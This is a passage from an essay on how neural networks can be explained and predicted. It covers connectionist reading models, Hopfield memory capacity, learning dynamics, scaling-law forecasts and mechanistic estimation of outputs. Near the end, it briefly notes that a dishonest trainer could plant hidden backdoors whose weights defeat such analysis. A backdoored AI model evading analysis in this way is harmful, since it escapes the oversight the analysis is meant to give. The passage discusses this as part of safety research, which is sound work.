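Goldsmith's best example is a study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice of deep dyslexia, a disorder in which people make both visual errors and errors of meaning when they read. An earlier network had produced the same mixture of errors when damaged. Plaut and Shallice varied its architecture, its training and the way they defined the task, and the mixture hardly changed. In all the versions, the meanings of familiar words had become attractors. This explanation does not depend on the number of units, so it answers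 the question about 325 or 326 units.

*Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (Seidenberg, 1993) similarly treats connectionism as a small set of general principles that apply in many domains, and so can yield explanatory theories rather than only descriptive ones. Goldsmith cites Seidenberg and McClelland's model of reading aloud as an example. Seidenberg and McClelland made the falsifiable claims that readers need no mental store of whole words and that a single process handles regular words, exceptions and made-up words. Coltheart had argued that no single procedure could read both "pint" and the made-up word "zint" correctly, but accepts that a network that did so would make the dispute empirical.

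A working simulation can refute a claim that something is impossible, even if nobody can explain how the simulation works. But to show that a single process was responsible, Plaut and McClelland had to look for specialised hidden units. Green also allows that a simulation adds to our knowledge if we can interpret its internal activity. Both sides therefore agree that running the network is not enough. They disagree about whether we have to identify what each unit does to interpret the network, and Goldsmith's example shows that we do not.

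### Explanation by generation

In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?*, Bedau (2008) gives simulation a larger role. He holds that a system's micro properties explain its weakly emergent ones, but only in an especially complicated way. The explanation follows every local cause and effect as it unfolds, which Bedau calls "crawling the causal web". On this view, the full record of a network's activations and weights explains its output, however long that record is.

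Such a record shows how the output came about. We can also learn what would have happened otherwise, in any number of cases, by changing an input or a weight and running the network again for each one. But Bedau had already conceded that these derivations may be too detailed for anyone to grasp and can hide simpler explanations of the same thing.

Bedau compares two patterns in the Game of Life that each send out a stream of six evenly spaced gliders. One is a heap of debris that happens to do so, and only the history of each cell explains its gliders. The other is a glider gun, a structure that fires gliders at regular intervals. The history of its cells also leads to the gliders, but we need the larger structure to explain why any gun of the same kind would have fired them, even if many of the details had been different.

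Outputs of a network can differ in the same way. The six neurons that make Llama follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel resemble a glider gun, because they have this effect in thousands of passages. A list of activations for one passage would omit that fact, so the explanation would be incomplete. Another output may depend on an accidental balance among thousands of small contributions that never recurs, and then the arithmetic may be the only explanation. Someone who has only run the network can't tell which case applies.

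### Explaining the training instead of the weights

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggest explaining a network by its architecture, the objective it learns to meet and the rule that changes its weights, rather than by its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, its millions of weights contain what it has learned about many kinds of object, and no one should expect a short summary of them. Lillicrap and Kording conjecture that brains can be explained in the same way, since the rules of development and learning may be far simpler than the resulting connections.

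Coltheart draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. Psychologists want to know what functional architecture people use to do a task. A trained network is of little use to them if nobody can discover the architecture that training produced. Coltheart therefore supports only networks whose connections the researcher sets by hand to express an existing theory. This guarantees that the researcher understands the model, but it gives up the chance of finding a solution nobody had thought of, such as the 1:2:4 ratio in the symmetry network.

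Lillicrap and Kording's proposal works well for questions about what networks trained in the same way have in common. It can help to explain why they generalise to similar inputs, or why a method that works for pictures also works for sound. However, the short code is incomplete without the training data, which may be enormous and supplies most of what a network learns. The explanation is also the same for two networks that differ only in their random starting weights, so it can't account for any difference in what they do.

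The symmetry network shows the limits of this approach even when the recipe is tiny. The recipe is enough to explain why the network detects symmetry, because training stopped only when the error was small. But we have to look at the weights to explain how the network does so, and why a single wrong weight would make it fail on particular rows.

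## Predicting a network's properties without running it

For some networks, theorists can calculate what a training recipe will produce without running it. Properties derived this way are not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition, because they can be worked out without simulation. The best examples are how much a network can remember, the order in which it learns, its average error and its average output.

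### How many memories a network can hold

Hopfield's storage rule adds a term for each memory to every weight, so the memories interfere with one another. By 1985 there were two apparently conflicting estimates of how many random patterns a network of $N$ units could hold. Hopfield had estimated 0.1 to 0.2 patterns per unit from simulations. Weisbuch and Posner had proved that the patterns are stable only if there are fewer than $N/(2\ln N)$ of them, a shrinking fraction of $N$ as networks grow. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) reconciled the two estimates in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* and put the limit for a large network at about 0.138 patterns per unit.

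The starting point is to ask whether a stored pattern is stable. Suppose a network holding $p$ random patterns is in the first one, $\xi^1$. If we multiply a unit's input by the state it should have, a positive result means that the unit stays correct. For a large network, the result is

$$\xi_i^1 h_i \approx 1 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_{\mu=2}^{p} \xi_i^1\,\xi_i^\mu\,\xi_j^\mu\,\xi_j^1$$

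The 1 is the signal, which comes from the first pattern's own term in the weights. The double sum is noise from all the other patterns. It has about $Np$ terms, each equally likely to be $+1/N$ or $-1/N$, so they mostly cancel and leave a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p/N}$. The unit goes wrong if the noise is below −1. With 1,000 units, this gives:

| Patterns stored | Standard deviation of the noise | Units expected to go wrong at first |
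|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.27 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| 138 | 0.37 | 3.6 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 12.7 |

Judging by these numbers, recall should get worse only gradually. But each wrong unit weakens the signal to the others, and the errors also tend to increase the pattern's chance resemblance to other memories, which adds noise. Amit and colleagues therefore looked for states in which the errors and the noise are consistent with each other. If $\alpha = p/N$ and $m$ is the overlap between the settled state and the memory, the conditions are

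$$m = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right), \qquad r = \frac{1}{(1-C)^2}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\alpha r}}\;e^{-m^2/2\alpha r}$$

The first equation gives the average agreement with the memory when the signal is $m$ and the noise has variance $\alpha r$. The quantity $C$ measures how readily units switch when their inputs change slightly, and $r$ is the factor by which this sensitivity increases the noise variance.

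At $\alpha = 0.138$, the solution is $m = 0.967$. The standard deviation of the noise is then about 0.45 instead of 0.37, and about 1.5% of the units are wrong. Above $\alpha = 0.138$, the only solution is $m = 0$, so the memory fails abruptly. A network with 1,000 units can therefore hold about 138 patterns if about 15 wrong units are acceptable, but only about 72 if recall has to be perfect. The earlier estimates were based on different standards of success.

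The theory also predicts when false memories like the one in the eight-unit network are stable. Equal mixtures of three stored patterns are stable only below about 0.03 patterns per unit, or 30 patterns in 1,000 units. Storing more patterns therefore eliminates these mixtures long before it destroys the memories of the patterns themselves, although the network can still settle in states that resemble none of them.

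These results assume random patterns and an infinitely large network. Amit and colleagues also used a mathematical simplification that they knew was not strictly valid, and thought the true limit might be slightly above 0.138. Small networks can exceed this limit. Hopfield's 30-unit network held five random patterns reasonably well, or 0.167 per unit. The eight-unit network holds three, or 0.375 per unit, because its patterns were chosen not to interfere with each other. The limit also depends on the storage rule. *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* points out that most work on capacity has assumed this one-shot rule, and shows that other weights can store far more patterns of a special kind. Even where the theory applies, it predicts how many units will be wrong but not which ones.

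### The order in which a network learns

The previous section derived the final weights of a linear network with a single hidden unit. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) derives how the weights change throughout learning in linear networks with many hidden units. These networks learn which properties belong to which items.

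A small example, similar to theirs, has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the table of items and properties into modes, each of which links a contrast between items to a contrast between properties. One mode captures what all four items have in common, one separates animals from plants, one separates the canary from the salmon, and one separates the oak from the rose. Each mode has a strength $s$, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. In suitable units, the four strengths are $\sqrt{7}$, $\sqrt{3}$, 1 and 1.

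If $a(t)$ is how much of a mode the network has learned by time $t$, starting from a small value $a_0$, then

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

where $\tau$ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The curve is S-shaped, because $a$ grows at a rate proportional to $a(s-a)$. Growth is slow while $a$ is tiny, speeds up as $a$ increases, and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. The time needed to learn a mode almost completely from a starting value of $\varepsilon$ is about

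$$t = \frac{\tau}{s}\ln\frac{s}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the network needs about $4.3\tau$ to learn the difference between animals and plants and $6.9\tau$ to learn the finer differences. At $2.8\tau$ it has learned 90% of the broad difference and only 21% of the finer ones. The network learns the broad difference first because more of the properties depend on it. This calculation uses the strengths of the modes and no information about individual hidden units.

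The equation also predicts temporary mistakes. At $2.8\tau$, the network's output for "flies" when given the salmon has risen from near 0 to about 0.37, although the correct answer is 0. The network has learned that the salmon is an animal, and that animals are more likely to fly than plants, but has barely begun to distinguish the salmon from the canary. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as the belief that worms have bones. A linear network without a hidden layer never makes these errors, because it learns every mode at the same relative pace.

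Saxe and colleagues also derived a threshold below which a network cannot pick out a category from noisy data. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, the number of items in the category multiplied by the number of properties typical of it must exceed $\sqrt{1000 \times 1600}$, or about 1,265. The network can therefore pick out a category of 40 items with 40 typical properties (a product of 1,600), but not one of 30 items with 30 typical properties (900). Simulations closely matched both this theory and the predicted learning curves.

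The theory determines the hidden patterns only up to a rotation. It gives the distances between the patterns for the canary, the salmon and the other items throughout training, but the role of any one hidden unit depends on the random starting weights. This supports the earlier argument for comparing separately trained networks by the distances between their patterns instead of by matching their units.

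The solution requires slow learning, small starting weights and nearly uncorrelated inputs. More importantly, linear networks cannot learn tasks like exclusive or. An earlier nonlinear network, trained on animals and plants, did learn broad distinctions before fine ones, which resembles the linear result but was not derived from it.

### How nonlinear networks form features

Nonlinear networks with small starting weights often learn in steps too. Their error stays nearly constant for a long time, drops suddenly, and then levels off again. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, explain this for networks with one hidden layer. At first all the hidden units are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output much. Learning then alternates between two stages:

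1. Each dormant unit adjusts its weights to match the error that remains, independently of the other dormant units. The better the match, the faster it grows.
2. When a unit becomes large enough, it joins the active units, which together reduce the error as far as they can. This changes what remains for the dormant units to match.

They tested the theory on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 20 numbers, 15 + 8 is 3. The input for each number was a fixed pattern of 20 values, shifted by that many places. The pattern was the sum of three waves of different frequencies, whose strengths (the sizes of their Fourier coefficients) were 10, 5 and 2.5.

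According to the theory, each hidden unit should specialise in one of the waves, and the network should learn the strongest wave first. The remaining loss at each stage is the sum of the squared strengths of the unlearned waves, divided by 20, so it should start at 6.56 and fall to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. A lower bound on the waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength multiplies the bound by eight if the dormant units start at the same size. In an experiment with 18 hidden units, the network learned the waves in the predicted order, and the units formed groups by frequency.

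This is the strongest of these theories for studying representations, because it predicts which features a nonlinear network will form. Formulas give the order and the loss levels, but the exact timing required simulating the two-stage procedure, which is simpler than ordinary training, from the network's own starting weights. This simulation gave the closest match to the experiment. Kunin and colleagues proved for only one simple kind of linear network that the procedure agrees with ordinary training as the starting weights approach zero.

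*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) derives the features that one class of nonlinear networks learns, and their order, from a single matrix calculated from the training data. The time before the network learns each feature is inversely proportional to the feature's strength, much as in Saxe's equation. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that depth changes how long linear networks take to learn their first feature. As the starting weights shrink, this time grows only logarithmically in networks with two layers of weights, but as a power law in deeper ones.

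Theories of this kind can also predict when features appear without correctly predicting how much they help. In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) predicted roughly how much data a network with one hidden layer needs before it suddenly starts learning features. Their basic theory greatly underestimated how much the network improved afterwards. It matched the learning curves only when they added a process in which the network increasingly favours the inputs that have already proved useful.

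### Forecasting the average loss

Many sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) derives this result for a simple model that learns its features one at a time, while its total excess loss follows a power law. In large language models, researchers had found such power laws by experiment long before anyone could derive them. These scaling laws relate a model's loss, its average error on new text, to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used for training. For computing power $C$, a typical law is

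$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of computing power would remove. Researchers train a series of small models, fit the three constants, and use the formula to forecast the loss of a much larger one. The forecast avoids running the large model, but not the small ones.

The best forecasts of a model's loss are now accurate to within 1%. In 2026, the Marin project released a series of language models that includes *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. Before training the largest model in the series, which has 25 billion parameters, the project registered a forecast of its final loss. The forecast was correct to within 0.2% and took 1/300 of the computing power used to train the model. Scaling laws also work for other kinds of data. *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the losses of five particle-physics models, trained with up to 113 times as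 much computing power as any model used to fit the scaling law. The largest error was 0.66%.

These percentages make the forecasts look slightly better than they are. The total loss includes $L_\infty$, which barely changes from model to model, so a 0.2% error in the total is a larger percentage of the part that training can reduce. Forecasts also become less certain the further they extrapolate, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains. If the estimate of $\alpha$ is wrong by 0.005, the reducible part of the forecast is off by about 1.2% at ten times the computing power and 2.9% at 300 times. A change in the training data or method can produce a different curve altogether.

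Superposition, in Olah's sense, may explain part of the pattern. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small network that has to store many features as directions in a space with only $m$ dimensions. If it stores just the most common features and ignores the others, the loss depends on how common the ignored ones are. If it stores them all, their directions overlap, and the loss comes mainly from the interference. For $\nu$ directions spread as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is

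$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}$$

which is close to $1/m$ when $\nu$ is much larger than $m$. With 50,000 directions, it is about 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the width of the model should therefore halve the loss from interference, almost regardless of how common each feature is.

To test this, Liu and colleagues examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depended on size fell as $1/m^{0.91 \pm 0.04}$, close to the predicted $1/m$. But wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues have no theory of how depth affects the loss. They also did not study how loss changes with the amount of data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that no theory can yet reliably predict scaling-law exponents in realistic settings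 before anyone measures them.

Predicting a model's abilities is harder than predicting its loss. The Marin page shows smaller models' scores on standard tests staying near chance even while the probabilities they give to the right answers steadily improve. The project therefore forecasts those probabilities first and converts them into test scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted scores directly, with an average error of less than three percentage points, for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power, but it fitted its scaling law only to models that already scored at least five points above chance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge.

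*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities if their training data have the same composition, even when their architectures differ. But a given ability can change irregularly as loss falls, and can even get worse.

We can infer even less about representations from the loss. In Liu's account, interference depends on how much the directions overlap overall, so swapping the directions of two equally common words would leave the loss unchanged. Someone could have forecast Llama's loss perfectly and still had no idea that the model would arrange the days of the week in a circle.

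### Estimating outputs from the weights

The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to outperform this random sampling by calculating the average from the weights. It adopted this goal in *Competing with sampling*, which makes it possible to measure how useful an analysis of the weights is.

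A single unit shows why this might work. Suppose it has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 from two independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution. Its activation is its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Since $0.6^2 + 0.8^2 = 1$, the total input also has a standard normal distribution, so the average activation is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Running the unit on 10,000 random inputs would give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.006.

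In later layers, the totals are no longer exactly normal or independent of one another. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that tracks the averages, the correlations and finer corrections, called higher cumulants, that describe how the distribution departs from a normal one. The method calculates how each layer changes these quantities until it reaches the output. A simulation also works through the network layer by layer, but this method follows a whole distribution of inputs at once instead of any particular input.

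The method was tested on networks with 256 units per layer and random weights, using about 17 billion samples to find the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, so sampling would have needed about 1,000 times as many runs to match them. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, because errors build up from layer to layer. In theory, wider layers would restore the advantage.

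The method is particularly useful for rare outputs. If an event happens less than once in 5,695 runs, a sample of 5,695 runs will often miss it, and guessing zero gives a smaller typical error than sampling. With a similar amount of computation, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error of less than 30%. This could matter for safety, because a rare but disastrous failure may never occur during ordinary training, so training would never correct it.

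Counting arithmetic operations favours the method somewhat, because the current program spends most of its running time on extra steps that add little to the count. More importantly, the guarantees apply only to networks with random weights, before training has given them any useful structure. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. *Competing with sampling* reports some progress on trained networks with two layers. The centre's post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the methods must handle trained networks to be useful in practice.

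Wu and colleagues conjecture that for any estimate from sampling or another method, some analysis of the network's mechanism can do at least as well with the same amount of computation. This would mean, for example, that we could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. They call the conjecture bold, and the results so far cover only a small part of it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the approach to other problems, including estimating how many solutions a random satisfiability problem has. Such estimates don't contradict the hardness results, which concern worst cases and exact answers.

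The conjecture also assumes that the analyst knows how training or some other process selected the weights. Without this assumption, the conjecture would be hard to reconcile with Goldwasser's hidden backdoors, because a dishonest trainer could choose weights that defeat the analysis.

### Averages, modes and limits

All these theories leave out detail. Simon and colleagues compare them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without tracking individual molecules. Physicists derive that law for an infinite number of molecules, but it describes finite amounts of gas well. Similarly, many theories of learning treat networks as approximations to infinitely large ones. Simon and colleagues consider theories that track every parameter of a practical network "all but hopeless". They also argue that a theory shouldn't try to describe everything, just as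 a map at the full scale of the world would be useless.

The theories mainly leave out the differences between networks made in the same way. Two Hopfield networks can hold the same number of random patterns but make errors at different units. Two of Saxe's networks learn the same distinctions in the same order, but their hidden patterns are rotated differently. Two language models can have the same loss but different representations. The Alignment Research Center's method is a partial exception because it starts from a particular network's weights. But it gives an average over inputs, and so far it works best when the weights have no learned structure.

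Theory can occasionally predict details of individual units as well. For modular addition, the analysis by Kunin and colleagues predicts that each hidden unit's weights form a wave with one of the frequencies in the input. It also specifies how the positions of the waves in a unit's incoming and outgoing weights must be related. It doesn't predict which units will join which group or where each wave will start, because these depend on the random initial weights.
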